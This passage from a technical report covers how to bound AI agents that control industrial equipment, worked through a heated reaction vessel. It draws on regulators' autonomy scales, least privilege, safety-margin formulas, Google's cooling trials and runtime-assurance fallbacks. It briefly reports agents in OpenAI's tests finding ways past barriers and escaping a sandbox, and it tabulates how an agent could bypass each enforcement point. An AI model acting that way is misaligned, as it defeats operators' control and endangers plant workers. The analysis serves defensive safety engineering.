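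The Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) sort AI systems on a chart by how much a failure would matter and how autonomous the AI is. At the lower levels of autonomy, called insight and collaboration, AI helps a person decide. At the operation level, AI decides under human supervision, and at full autonomy it decides with little or no human involvement. The regulators cite the NRC's AI strategic plan for these terms.

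The regulators' expectations depend on whether anyone can check the AI's output before it takes effect. An AI tool that helps engineers design a safety system could introduce a serious error, but the engineers have time to find it, so the regulators expect a robust verification process. If AI optimises a control or protection algorithm while the plant runs, there may be no time for a check, so either the AI has to work properly or a more robust system has to contain its failure. For some uses, the regulators think the consequences of a failure could be so severe that an operator would find the AI very hard to justify.

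They are less concerned about a robot that replaces people at a glove box, a sealed enclosure for handling hazardous material. The risk that the AI damages the enclosure may be negligible compared with the radiation dose that workers avoid. Most advice on agents omits this comparison and treats autonomy mainly as a source of risk. If the vessel's operators had to stand beside it to adjust the heat, an agent that let them leave the room might be justified even if it overheated the vessel slightly more often.

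EASA uses a finer scale. Its March 2024 concept paper, as EASA explains there, turns on who selects and carries out an action:

- At Level 1 the AI informs or advises, and a person takes every decision and action.
- At Level 2 the AI can choose and carry out actions automatically, while a person keeps full oversight and can override it at any time.
- At Level 3 the AI has full authority, either with a person monitoring remotely or with nobody involved.

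The 2025 proposal covers Levels 1 and 2. In June 2026, EASA published a draft of its next concept paper, which explores Level 3, and accepted comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

EASA also sets a limit based on criticality, and this limit matters more for separation. Aircraft engineers grade each item of software or hardware by how serious its failure would be, with A as the most serious. For supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, EASA said in 2024 that it would initially accept no machine-learning component containing items graded A or B. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, it would accept only grade D. It promised to revisit these limits once it had more experience.

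Under the rule that Rushby described, a machine-learning item that shared a computer with flight-critical software without separation would need grade A, which EASA would not initially accept. So although EASA's limit is about criticality, it makes separation a condition of approval for any machine-learning item placed beside the most critical functions. The 2024 paper did not yet cover language models, so designers would have even less guidance for placing an LLM agent there.

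### What the AI does for a safety function

Another way to decide how much evidence an AI system needs is to ask what part it plays in the safety function, such as cutting the heat at 180 °C. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI, uses four main "usage levels":

- **A:** the AI runs inside the safety system. The report separates AI that can make the system's decisions automatically from AI that cannot, such as a diagnostic aid.
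- **B:** engineers use the AI to develop the safety system, for example to write the shutdown program.
- **C:** the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly.
- **D:** the AI is outside the safety function, and separation together with control of its behaviour keeps it from affecting that function.

An agent that only writes reports from behind a one-way link belongs at D, as long as nobody relies on the reports for safety. The heating agent belongs at C even if the shutdown system is fully air-gapped, because the agent's mistakes change how often that system has to act. An agent that reprograms the shutdown logic would be at B even if it is never connected to the plant while the plant is running, so checking only for live access is not enough to classify an agent.

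The report also divides AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough to develop and review Class I. They do not fully cover Class II, but engineers can identify further methods that fill the gaps. No known set of methods is sufficient for Class III. A language model with a safety function would probably fall into Class III, because nobody can yet specify its behaviour fully or verify it against such a specification. That agrees with CISA's advice against using these models for safety decisions.

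ISO/IEC TS 22440 is the successor to this technical report. As a technical specification, it can contain requirements that a supplier claims to meet, whereas a technical report only informs. These requirements bind a plant only if a law, a regulator or a contract refers to them.

Under the AI Act, the rules also depend on the AI's role. The Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. Such a component can be high-risk if it is used in the operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The duties for these high-risk systems now start in December 2027. A safety component can also be high-risk if it is part of a product, such as machinery or pressure equipment, that needs an outside assessment under EU product law. Those duties start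 in August 2028.

The Act's coverage is uneven. The vessel belongs to a chemical plant, which is not on the list of infrastructure, so the agent would probably be high-risk only if it counted as a safety component of a regulated product. If the same agent controlled chlorine dosing at a town's waterworks, the infrastructure route might apply. The definition of a safety component seems to include any component whose failure endangers people, but a recital, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes infrastructure safety components as systems that directly protect people or equipment and that the installation does not need in order to function. An agent that runs the dosing is part of normal operation, so it would not count as a safety component under that description.

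EASA wrote its 2025 proposal so that the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems would apply to aircraft through aviation's own rules.

### Safeguards that the regimes expect

The choice of technology comes before any safeguard. CISA advises owners to consider whether an established tool meets the need before they turn to AI, and the nuclear regulators prefer the simplest technology that does the job, because engineers can analyse how it fails. An ordinary controller can hold the vessel at a fixed temperature, so the owner needs a better reason to use an agent, such as saving fuel by adapting the heating to each batch.

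If the owner goes ahead, CISA wants every process that uses AI to have a way back to traditional automation or manual control. Operators should set thresholds for switching back, such as when the AI's performance falls below an agreed standard. They should also include AI failures in their emergency procedures and know how to bypass or replace the AI. CISA warns that reliance on AI can erode the skills needed to run equipment by hand, so staff who never practise manual control may be unable to take over after a few years. It suggests training staff to check the AI against other evidence, including vibration, voltage readings and their own senses.

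The fallback has to be somewhere the agent cannot change it. If the old controller's program sits on a workstation that the agent can edit, one mistake could remove both the normal control and the fallback. Pushing data out of operational technology (OT), as CISA prefers, would prevent this, but only if the agent does not need to control the heater.

In the same guidance, CISA asks operators to log an AI system under an identity distinct from those of people and ordinary machines, which would expose an agent working under an engineer's account. It recommends testing first on equipment built for testing, then on realistic non-production systems with real hardware, and only then in the live plant. Some OT devices now come with built-in AI and may need an internet connection to work. CISA therefore advises buyers to ask whether a device can run without continuous access to the supplier's cloud,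 and to keep the ability to turn its AI features on or off.

The agentic guidance is more detailed about access. Its central idea is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend credentials that expire when a job ends and a fresh check of permission at each request. If permission is checked only at start-up, an agent can keep its access after circumstances change. For example, an agent given legitimate access to the vessel's alarm settings for a maintenance week could still have it when production resumes. The agencies also want to prevent agents from changing their own privileges and from writing to the logs that record their actions.

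They recommend incremental deployment, starting with clearly defined low-risk tasks and adding access and autonomy in stages. Evaluation should continue throughout, so that the owner can extend the agent's authority or reduce it after failures. A person should first approve any action where an error would have serious consequences, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. Otherwise, an agent that misjudged the danger of an action would also misjudge whether to ask. In a later notice on agents, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) added that controls may include live monitoring and a means of interrupting or halting an agent.

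The agencies advise organisations to put resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency until the standards and tests mature. Reversibility is easier to achieve in IT, where a backup can restore a deleted file, than in a chemical plant. An operator can undo a two-degree drop in temperature, but not the start of a runaway reaction, in which the heat released speeds up the reaction further. Some actions are reversible only for a while, so the test for any action on the reaction vessel should be whether somebody can undo it before harm occurs.

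The nuclear regulators add a reason for placing safeguards outside the AI. They wrote in 2024 that no method existed to quantify the probability that an AI component fails. The vessel's calculation requires a failure probability for every layer. If the owner let an agent respond to the overheating alarm instead of the operator, a cautious engineer without a credible failure rate would give that layer no credit. The calculated accident rate would then be ten times the original figure, the same as with a silenced alarm, even if the agent usually responded well. The regulators' answer is to have conventional systems limit the AI's outputs. If every output in the allowed range is safe, the plant's safety depends on the limiter, which engineers know how to analyse.

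### Does a human in the loop block useful automation?

A human-in-the-loop rule would make an agent pointless, as people often object, if it required an operator to approve every action. An agent that adjusts the heating every five minutes would make 288 requests a day, and approving them all would take the operator about as much effort as adjusting the heating by hand.

None of the regimes requires a person to approve each step the agent takes. CISA asks for limits on unsupervised control, and the points where a person intervenes can be set at thresholds. If 99% of the agent's adjustments stayed within the owner's limits, the operator would see about three requests a day. At EASA's Level 2, the AI can act automatically as long as a person can override it. The AI Act requires that people can oversee a high-risk system and stop it, but not that they approve each step. The agentic guidance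 reserves human approval for high-impact actions.

The objection is stronger against the advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks. No approval process would make the vessel's heater low-risk. An owner who follows this advice strictly will miss out on any fuel savings the agent could have made. The agencies accept such losses for now because they put containing risk ahead of efficiency.

Fast processes cause a different difficulty. CISA gives latency, the delay before a system responds, as one reason to limit AI control without a human, yet a person is usually slower than a computer. To prevent harm, a person must act within the process safety time, the time between the start of a dangerous upset and the harm it causes if nobody intervenes. If the vessel could go from normal to dangerous in 20 seconds, an operator who needs a minute to respond could not protect it under any approval rule.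 The nuclear regulators deal with this better because they look to a more robust automatic system when nobody can verify the AI's output in time.

The rule may therefore protect too little, and the regulators know it. EASA wrote that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that the person needs a workable role, with training, alerts and the means to override and recover. Judging whether operators can stay attentive to a system that rarely fails requires evidence on human supervision.

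### What counts as adequate

Much of CISA's advice is not quantified. It calls for "adequate" transparency and "sufficient" testing, and asks owners to limit AI's active control without saying how far. Its worked example, an AI system that predicts generator failures, includes targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and a requirement that network traffic stay below 80% of capacity. But CISA asks only that false alarms be "rare", although this is the requirement that most affects the operator's attention.

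Suppose the vessel's agent raises one false overheating alarm a month. Real overheating occurs once every ten years on average, so the operator would receive 120 false alarms for each real one. That is far too many, although many owners would call one false alarm a month rare. CISA advises making this comparison between false alarms and the rate of real events, but does not give an acceptable ratio.

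The nuclear regulators want an independent system of "sufficient reliability" to back up an uncertain AI, but say their chart does not show how to quantify the risk. Under the agentic guidance, each organisation classifies its own actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and extends an agent's autonomy based on evaluation. However, according to the guidance, gaps in current methods can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". An owner could therefore follow every stage of the process and still have little reason to trust the result.

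Some of this vagueness is justified. CISA's guidance has to cover dams, power grids and factories, and a single temperature margin or response time would be wrong for most of them. AI also changes faster than committees can write standards. But conventional safety equipment is used in the same variety of plants, and IEC 61511 still sets numerical grades of reliability for it. EASA initially refused AI items graded A or B, which shows that a regulator can set a clear limit on AI before it can measure the AI's reliability.

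Without such lines, two owners can follow the same advice and get very different protection. One might let the agent set any temperature with approval from an operator who accepts 200 requests a shift. The other might fix a ceiling of 160 °C in equipment that the agent cannot change, and alert the operator when the agent reaches that ceiling. Both could claim to have a human in the loop, but only the second has a safeguard that works when the operator is not paying attention.

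The owner can make "adequate" precise by working backwards from the accident rate. To keep the original rate with the same alarm and shutdown system, the owner must limit overheating from all causes, including the agent, to 0.1 times a year. Faults that also disable both the alarm and the shutdown system must occur in well below 1 in 1,000 overheating episodes. An engineer can test a design against these requirements, and the owner would need a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, to show that the plant meets them.

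## Which operating limits can hold an agent, and where should they be set?

The plant's owner needs operating limits to specify which of an agent's commands the equipment should refuse, because a target accident rate doesn't specify this. Operating limits are bounds on what an agent may reach, change or command, and they are enforced by something outside the agent. Some restrict access by limiting which tools the agent can use, for how long, and for which kinds of action. Others restrict physical values, such as how hot the vessel may get, how quickly its temperature may change, or how often the agent may adjust it.

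The heated vessel needs both kinds. An agent that can change only the heating target could still set it to 500 °C. A ceiling on the target would not stop the agent from overheating the vessel if its account also allowed it to edit the ceiling.

### Limits on access

Least privilege becomes practical once somebody lists the access the agent's task needs. To adjust the heating, the agent has to read the temperature, the pressure and the heater's power, and write only the heating target. It does not need write access to alarm settings, shutdown logic, thermometer calibrations or user accounts, so its account should not have it.

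Even an agent with a short list of permissions can misuse one of them. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes software that runs language-model agents on a user's own computer and decides which of their actions to allow. Its table of threats separates an over-privileged action, such as modifying files outside the task, from a "confused deputy", an agent that uses a legitimate permission for an unintended purpose. Cutting permissions prevents the first, but it does little about a heating agent that misuses the one number it must be able to write. Jin and colleagues state that their software gives no formal safety guarantee.

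In a design for agents that administer cloud systems, the agent holds no credentials at all. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, let it only propose a change, which then goes through several steps:

1. A compiler turns the proposal into a contract that names the target, the conditions before and after the change, and the way to undo it.
2. A policy check scores the possible consequences and decides which approvals the contract needs.
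3. If the contract gets them, the system issues a signed certificate, valid for that contract alone and only for a set time.
4. A separate program, the broker, verifies the certificate and makes the change with its own narrowly scoped credentials.

Just before acting, the broker also checks that nobody has revoked the certificate and that the system has not moved too far from the state the approval was based on. The second check would matter on the vessel, where raising the target by five degrees is routine at 120 °C and dangerous at 172 °C. If an approval waits in a queue for half an hour, the vessel may be much hotter by the time the broker acts on it. The only measurements He and Yu report are preliminary ones of feasibility, from 2,500 attempts to get proposals through a prototype.

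Expiring credentials work less well on a plant than on a computer network, because expiry blocks new commands but leaves old ones in force. If the agent sets the target to 170 °C and its access ends a minute later, the heater keeps running to that target with nobody adjusting it. The end of access therefore has to trigger an action, such as restoring the ordinary recipe's target. Time windows have the same weakness. Restricting the agent to hours when an operator is on duty is sensible, provided that its last target is safe to leave in place overnight.

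Irreversible actions need stricter treatment than a general risk score gives them. He and Yu's score is a weighted sum of the number of resources affected, extra privileges, sensitive data, irreversibility and uncertainty. Suppose the five weights are equal and each factor is scored from 0 to 1. A completely irreversible action that scores 0 on the other four factors gets 0.2, while a reversible action that scores 0.5 on those four gets 0.4. Their design allows for such cases because its policy can require stronger approval for a whole class of actions, whatever their score. For the vessel, that class would include adding a reagent, which can't be removed afterwards.

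The broker blocks the most consequential changes if it cannot confirm that a certificate is still valid. This is usually safe in a computer system, but a gate that blocked every command to the vessel would also prevent the agent from turning the heat down. The vessel's gate should let the agent lower the heating target even when its certificate has lapsed, unless cooling could be dangerous, for example because the contents could solidify and clog a pipe.

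### Deriving the safety margin

Once the agent can legitimately write a heating target, limits on physical values have to constrain what it does with that permission. The main limit is the temperature at which the agent's authority ends. The vessel should stay below 180 °C, where the shutdown system acts. The agent's limit has to be lower than that, because the vessel keeps getting hotter while a correction takes effect and the thermometer may read low.

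Suppose the contents can heat up by at most 2 °C a minute, a correction takes 3 minutes to work, and the thermometer may be wrong by 1 °C. When the thermometer reads *L*, the true temperature may already be *L* + 1. During the next 3 minutes it can rise by another 2 × 3 = 6 °C. The vessel stays at or below 180 °C only if *L* + 1 + 6 ≤ 180. In general,

limit = danger point − (fastest rise × delay before correction works) − sensor error,

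which for the vessel is 180 − (2 × 3) − 1 = 173 °C. At that reading control must pass from the agent to something simpler.

The delay is the easiest term to underestimate. It includes the wait for the next reading, the time the equipment takes to process that reading and switch, and the time during which heat stored in the heater keeps flowing into the vessel. If the equipment checked the temperature only every five minutes, the delay would grow by up to five minutes, and the limit would fall to 180 − (2 × 8) − 1 = 163 °C.

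People who calculate a delay often leave parts of it out. In Google's podcast episode *The One With Data Centers and Peter Pellerzi*, an engineer describes a rehearsal for refuelling a data centre's generators. The planners knew that each lorry carried 7,200 gallons of fuel but had forgotten that it could pump at most 300 gallons a minute. Emptying a lorry therefore takes at least 24 minutes, plus the time to connect hoses and clear the security gate. An owner can likewise measure the vessel's delay with a test, by cutting the heat at a harmless temperature and timing how long the contents keep warming.

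When a limit protects against the agent, the delay in the formula must be that of whatever takes over, because the agent cannot be relied on to correct its own mistake. Phaidra (2026), a company that sells AI control for cooling systems, claims in a press release that its agent cut the response delay in liquid-cooled data centres from 3–5 minutes to under 10 seconds. Even if that is accurate, the owner should not use the shorter delay to set such a limit.

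The fastest rise may also vary with temperature, as in a runaway reaction. Suppose the rise is 2 °C a minute at 174 °C and doubles with every 10 °C. From 174 °C, the vessel would gain about 7.8 °C in 3 minutes instead of 6 °C, and a limit of 173 °C would let it reach almost 182 °C. Using the rise at the danger point, about 3 °C a minute, gives a safer limit of 170 °C. This works only while the reaction is slow enough for the correction to stop it. If cutting the heat no longer stops the rise, there is no delay to put in the formula, and the limit has to be below the temperature at which the reaction sustains itself.

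Limits on speed and frequency complement the ceiling. If equipment outside the agent held the rise to 1 °C a minute, the ceiling could be raised to 176 °C. But a cap on the size of each adjustment limits only how fast the agent can move the target, not how far. An agent that may raise the target by half a degree every five minutes can raise it by 6 °C an hour, which would take it from 120 °C to 173 °C in under nine hours. A cap on the number of changes mainly protects equipment that wears out when it switches on and off, and gives people time to see the effect of one change before the next.

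### From fences to measured distance

Robot makers faced the same problem when they wanted people and robots to share a workspace. A fence separates the two completely but prevents them from working together. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), industrial sites usually replace the fence with a light curtain, which stops the robot when somebody crosses the beam. A system that continuously measures the person's position can let the robot start again once the person is far enough away.

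How far is enough depends on the protective separation distance, the shortest distance allowed between a person and any dangerous moving part of the robot. It comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for collaborative robots whose requirements have since moved into ISO 10218:2025. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) and *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) set out its terms, which add up as

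S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

For example, suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the specification's default when the person's speed isn't measured, and the robot moves towards the person at 0.5 m/s. The robot takes 0.1 s to react and 0.4 s to stop.

| Term | Meaning | Worked value |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | Distance the person covers while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.80 m |
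| S_r | Distance the robot covers before it starts to brake | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 m |
| S_s | Distance the robot covers while braking | 0.10 m |
| C | How far a body part can intrude before the sensor detects it | 0.20 m, together with Z_d and Z_r |
| Z_d | Uncertainty about the person's position | Included above |
| Z_r | Uncertainty about the robot's position | Included above |
| **S_p** | **Protective separation distance** | **1.15 m** |

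The first three terms correspond to the vessel's rise during the delay, and the others to its sensor error. The person's walking accounts for 70% of the total, so making the robot stop sooner would reduce it most. The result also depends on the person walking; someone running at 3 m/s would need 1.85 m.

The inputs have to be consistent with one another. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* calculates a separation of 0.236 m, before adding sensor uncertainty, for an arm moving at up to 5 m/s with a reaction time of 4 ms, a stopping time of 100 ms and a stopping distance of 50 mm. But an arm that brakes evenly from 5 m/s in 100 ms travels 250 mm, five times the assumed distance, so a person standing at the calculated separation could be hit even though the formula is correct. Correcting the stopping distance raises the separation to about 0.44 m.

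A limit also depends on where the measurement is taken. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) used the same walking and robot speeds and calculated a minimum of about 0.8 m, which it describes as the distance between the person and the robot's base. Since the specification measures from any dangerous moving part, the arm's reach needs to be added to a distance measured from the base. Leaving it out would be like measuring the vessel's temperature at the outlet when the hottest liquid is beside the heater.

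Designers can also turn the formula round and ask how fast the robot may move at the distance it has. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes a common arrangement of three zones, in which the robot runs at full speed, slows down or stops as the person approaches. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) instead calculates a maximum speed continuously from the current distance. In the worked example, the robot brakes at 1.25 m/s², so at speed *v* the required distance is

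1.6 × (0.1 + *v*/1.25) + 0.1*v* + *v*²/2.5 + 0.2.

When the person is 1.15 m away, the robot may move at 0.5 m/s. If the person comes within 0.8 m, the robot must slow to about 0.29 m/s, and at 0.36 m it must be stationary.

The vessel could have the same kind of sliding limit. At a reading of *T* °C, the temperature could rise by at most (180 − 1 − *T*) ÷ 3 degrees a minute, which is 4 °C at 167 °C, 2 °C at 173 °C and zero at 179 °C. A sliding limit wastes less of the operating range than a fixed ceiling, but it works only if the equipment can keep the rise within it, which a heater cannot do when the heat comes from a reaction.

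More calculation can shrink the margin further. Some systems calculate every position that the robot and the person could reach before the robot stops, overestimating the range rather than underestimating it. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* reports that the robot can then keep working with a person about 0.2 m away. This works only as long as the measurements never lapse. ISO/TS 15066 also offers an approach that depends less on measuring distance, which lets a moving robot touch a person if the contact energy stays below a threshold for the part of the body concerned. The vessel's equivalent would be a heater too weak to bring the contents to 180 °C, which may be the best limit available for a process that needs only 150 °C.

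### Google's cooling system

Google let an AI system adjust industrial equipment within limits several years before language-model agents appeared. The company's AI laboratory reported that machine learning had cut the energy used for cooling at a data centre by 40% (DeepMind, 2016). At that stage the system recommended settings, and operators decided whether to apply them. The operators found this too much work and asked whether they could get the same savings without that work.

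By August 2018 the system was directly controlling the cooling at several data centres. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how possible actions would affect energy use, and chose the combination that would use the least energy within its safety constraints. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, list eight safeguards. The system discarded actions it was uncertain about and checked the others against constraints the operators had written. The data centre's control system then checked each command against its own constraints. If the AI broke a constraint, control returned smoothly to the ordinary rules, and operators could also take over at any time.

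Google deliberately narrowed the AI's operating range and acknowledged that this gave up some energy savings. The improvement over the historical baseline still rose from 12% at the launch of autonomous control to about 30% nine months later. The 40% and 30% figures come from different sites and different measures of efficiency, so the gap between them does not show how much energy saving was lost to the limits.

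A later account gives the limits themselves. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, report trials that Google and its AI laboratory ran with Trane, a maker of building controls. Reinforcement learning is a method by which a program improves its choices from their measured results. One trial cooled several buildings on a university campus, the other a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. The agent controlled 12 settings and had all three kinds of limit on physical values:

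- **Ranges:** it could set each chiller's water temperature between 40 and 52 °F (about 4 to 11 °C), and the flow of condenser water between 700 and 5,400 gallons a minute.
- **Steps:** it could change a continuous setting only in multiples of a fixed step, and between a smallest and a largest change.
- **Frequency:** it could not switch chillers on and off more than once every two hours.

The agent had 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on what the sensors should read afterwards. The difference matters for any plant because a program can check with certainty whether a proposed setting lies within a range, but it can only predict whether the water will get too warm. The agent generated up to 100,000 permitted combinations at each step. An ensemble of ten neural networks then predicted the results, and the agent discarded combinations that might break a sensor constraint. The more their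 predictions differed, the wider the margin the agent kept. The building's own management system made further safety checks and could alter a command before passing it on.

The agent had no control until a building operator turned a switch. It was disabled automatically if it broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance or found no permitted action. Google's team and Trane could also disable it by hand, and after that someone at Trane had to turn the switch again before it could resume. The agent and Trane's ordinary controls alternated days in charge for three months at each of two sites. The agent used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and broke the sensor constraints about as often as the ordinary controls did. That is encouraging for routine operation, but three months at two sites is little evidence about rare upsets, and mistakes there usually led only to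 an uncomfortable building.

It is unclear how widely Google uses such control now. Data Centre Magazine (2026) wrote that Google deployed the system across its global fleet from 2016, achieving the 40% saving. That seems inconsistent with Google's own account, in which direct control came two years later and covered several data centres. The summary of the Google podcast lists AI for optimising cooling plants among its topics, so the company is evidently still interested. Gao now runs Phaidra, which says it uses reinforcement learning to operate customers' plants directly. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) cautions that reported savings from AI cooling are often not comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator can achieve.

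### How limits fail

Google's trials went well partly because engineers kept correcting the limits. Problems like the ones they found would be more serious on a vessel that can injure people.

Actions that are safe one at a time can be dangerous together. He and Yu give the example of an agent that opens a firewall, widens an account's permissions, reverts a program to an older version and exports its logs. Each step may pass its own check even though the sequence exposes private data. Suppose an agent may also reduce the flow of cooling water to the vessel to save pumping costs. With less cooling, the fastest rise might be 4 °C a minute instead of 2. An agent that kept to both its 173 °C heating limit and its cooling limit could then bring the contents to 173 + 1 + (4 × 3) = 186 °C.

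A joint limit would prevent this, for instance by forbidding reduced cooling above 150 °C. But there are soon too many combinations of settings to study each one by hand. The 12 settings in Google's trials form 66 pairs and 220 groups of three. Joint limits can also contradict one another. Luo and colleagues sometimes found that the constraints left the agent with no permitted action, and that the ordinary controls had taken sensible actions that the constraints forbade. They relaxed the constraints with Trane's help. On a hazardous plant, relaxing a limit changes a safety margin, so each change should get the same analysis as the original limit.

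Slow drift can also defeat limits, but without a sudden event. If the vessel's thermometer gradually comes to read 5 °C too low, the true temperature at the 173 °C limit is 178 °C, and the vessel can reach 184 °C before the correction works. In Google's trials, mineral scale and dirt reduced the chillers' performance over months, and sensors drifted from their calibrated readings. Some sensors were stuck on one value, and some used different units from the constants in the constraints. A limit of 173 compared with a reading in the wrong unit might never act, or might act all the time.

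An optimising agent makes this worse because it tends to work right at the limit if that is where the savings are. Google's agent sometimes tried to keep the main water supply as warm as its 45 °F limit allowed. One chiller's thermometer read 2 °F higher than the main supply's, so the agent learned to set that chiller to 47 °F to get 45 °F water in the supply. The adjustment was clever, but if a technician had corrected the chiller's thermometer overnight, the same setting would have produced water at 47 °F until the agent adapted. When a human operator normally stays ten degrees below a limit, an error like this causes no breach and goes unnoticed, but it does cause a breach when an agent is already running at the limit.

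A limit may also suit only one operating mode. The equipment in Google's trials had a warm-weather mode, in which chillers did the cooling, and a cold-weather mode, in which the water could lose its heat without them. The modes had different actions and constraints, and the agent could decide when to switch. In the chemical plant, a limit of 173 °C might be right for the usual product but useless during cleaning if the solvent boils at 80 °C. The owner can give each mode its own limit, but then the equipment needs a signal showing which mode the plant is in. If the agent supplies that signal, it chooses its own limit. A valve's position or a switch turned by the operator would be better evidence.

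Some hazards will be missing from the list. The facility managers in Google's trials could recognise a bad situation when they saw one, but they found it hard to list all the bad situations in advance and had never had to express their constraints so exactly. Experienced people know many limits they have never written down, and an agent will observe only the written ones. A partial remedy is to confine the agent to conditions in which the plant has already run safely for years, as Google did when it narrowed the operating range, but the agent may then miss the unfamiliar settings that make it valuable. One of Google's operators said he was amazed that the AI had learned to use winter weather to produce colder water than usual. On a vessel, a similarly unexpected setting might be a saving or an unlisted hazard, and the owner would want to find out which before the agent tried it.

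### Where the enforcement point must sit

All of these failures can occur while the agent obeys its limits. Whether the agent can disobey them depends on the enforcement point, the component that blocks or alters forbidden actions. A limit binds the agent only if the agent can neither change this component nor bypass it.

| Where the 173 °C limit sits | What would let the agent exceed it |
|---|---|
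| In the agent's instructions | Misreading or disregarding them |
| In the program that sends the agent's commands | Editing that program, or reaching the heater another way |
| In the heater's controller, under an engineer's account | Getting hold of that account |
| In a separate device between controller and heater, with its own thermometer and no network connection | Persuading a person to change or bypass it |

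Google's agent could safely hold many of its limits in its own software because it picked numbers from a list and had no tool for rewriting the filter that shortened the list. The local control system also checked its commands. But if a language-model agent can write and run programs, its filter may be a file on a computer it can reach, and the agents in OpenAI's cyber tests looked for ways past barriers that kept them from a good score.

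Blocking changes to the device is not enough if the agent has another route to the heater. He and Yu state that their guarantee depends on the infrastructure accepting changes only from the broker. If an old maintenance account can still switch the heater directly, the agent could use it without a certificate. The evidence behind each decision is another weak point, because their system can detect unsigned or malformed reports but not false ones signed by an authorised source. The vessel's limiter therefore needs a thermometer that the agent cannot calibrate and, if it counts changes per hour, a clock that the agent cannot set.

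Relying on limits partly brings back the formal separation that the owner was trying to do without, because the owner still has to prove separation somewhere. But the proof can be much smaller. The owner has to show that the agent cannot reach one small device, which compares a temperature with a number and opens a switch. The owner does not have to show that a large and unpredictable agent is harmless, or cut it off from the heater it is supposed to adjust. Engineers know how to test such a device, and it has far less room for unknown flaws than the shared package store through which OpenAI's agents escaped.

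The device can enforce a ceiling on temperature or its rate of rise, because these depend on a few readings, but it cannot detect whether a sequence of twenty permitted actions creates a hazard. A device complex enough to attempt this would be harder to analyse and easier to get around. The owner should therefore put the limits that prevent injury in the simple device and leave those that protect efficiency or product quality to ordinary software, because their failure does less harm.

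Someone must still be able to change the limit. Google expected to widen its AI's operating range as the technology matured, and the vessel's owner will want to do the same if the agent saves fuel and spends much of its time at 173 °C. A higher limit is justified only if the fastest rise, the delay or the sensor error has become smaller, or if the danger point has risen. Fuel savings don't show that any of these has happened, and the agent's account should have no part in changing the limit.

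## How can a simpler controller take over before a limit is crossed?

A limit of 173 °C protects the vessel only if something reliable takes control when the temperature reaches it. The usual arrangement is called runtime assurance. An unproven controller, here the agent, runs the process while a small, proven monitor checks the process's state. A proven fallback controller takes over before the process becomes unrecoverable. The agent can be as complex as needed because the safety argument is about the simpler monitor and fallback controller.

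A takeover of this kind saved an F-16 student pilot in May 2016. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues recount in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) that he passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor was still shouting over the radio when the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The unproven controller here was a person, but the method works the same way with an AI agent.

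### Simplex and the aviation standard

*ASTM F3269* (Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues) traces the idea to the Simplex architecture, a term Seto and colleagues proposed in 1998. Lui Sha applied the architecture to aerospace in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a general way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

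*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with two sorting programs. A programmer has proved that the slow one is correct but cannot prove anything about the fast one. The fast program runs first and can only rearrange the items, not change, add or delete them. A short check then tests whether the list is in order. If the check fails or the fast program runs out of time, the slow program sorts the list, so the result is always correct.

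A heating command is harder to check than a sorted list, because nobody can tell from a request for two more degrees whether it is the best choice. Sha argues that it doesn't have to be the best, because the system can safely carry out any command that leaves the process in a state the simple controller can still handle. In his Boeing 777 example, the sophisticated normal flight controller should stay within the conditions that a second controller can manage. The second controller uses control laws developed for the 747, which had by then been in use for over 25 years.

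*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) turns the idea into a voluntary standard. The standards body ASTM wrote it with uncrewed aircraft in mind, but its parts also apply easily to the vessel.

| Part | Name in F3269 | On the vessel |
|---|---|---|
| Unproven controller | Complex function | The agent, which proposes how much to heat |
| Data check | Input manager | A program that rejects impossible thermometer readings |
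| Monitor | Safety monitor | A comparison of the temperature and its rate of rise with a threshold |
| Switch | RTA switch | A relay that passes on either the agent's command or the fallback's, never both |
| Fallback controller | Recovery function | A plain controller that cuts the heat |

The standard also distinguishes the limit the system must never cross from an inner threshold at which the fallback takes over. The vessel already has both, with the limit at 180 °C and the threshold at 173 °C.

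Runtime assurance shifts the burden of proof from the agent to the monitor, switch and fallback. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, these must meet the assurance level that the agent would otherwise have needed for its job. If a failure of the heating control could kill someone, the relay and the plain controller need evidence appropriate to that risk. The owner can then replace the agent without repeating the proof, which is valuable when suppliers release new AI models every few months.

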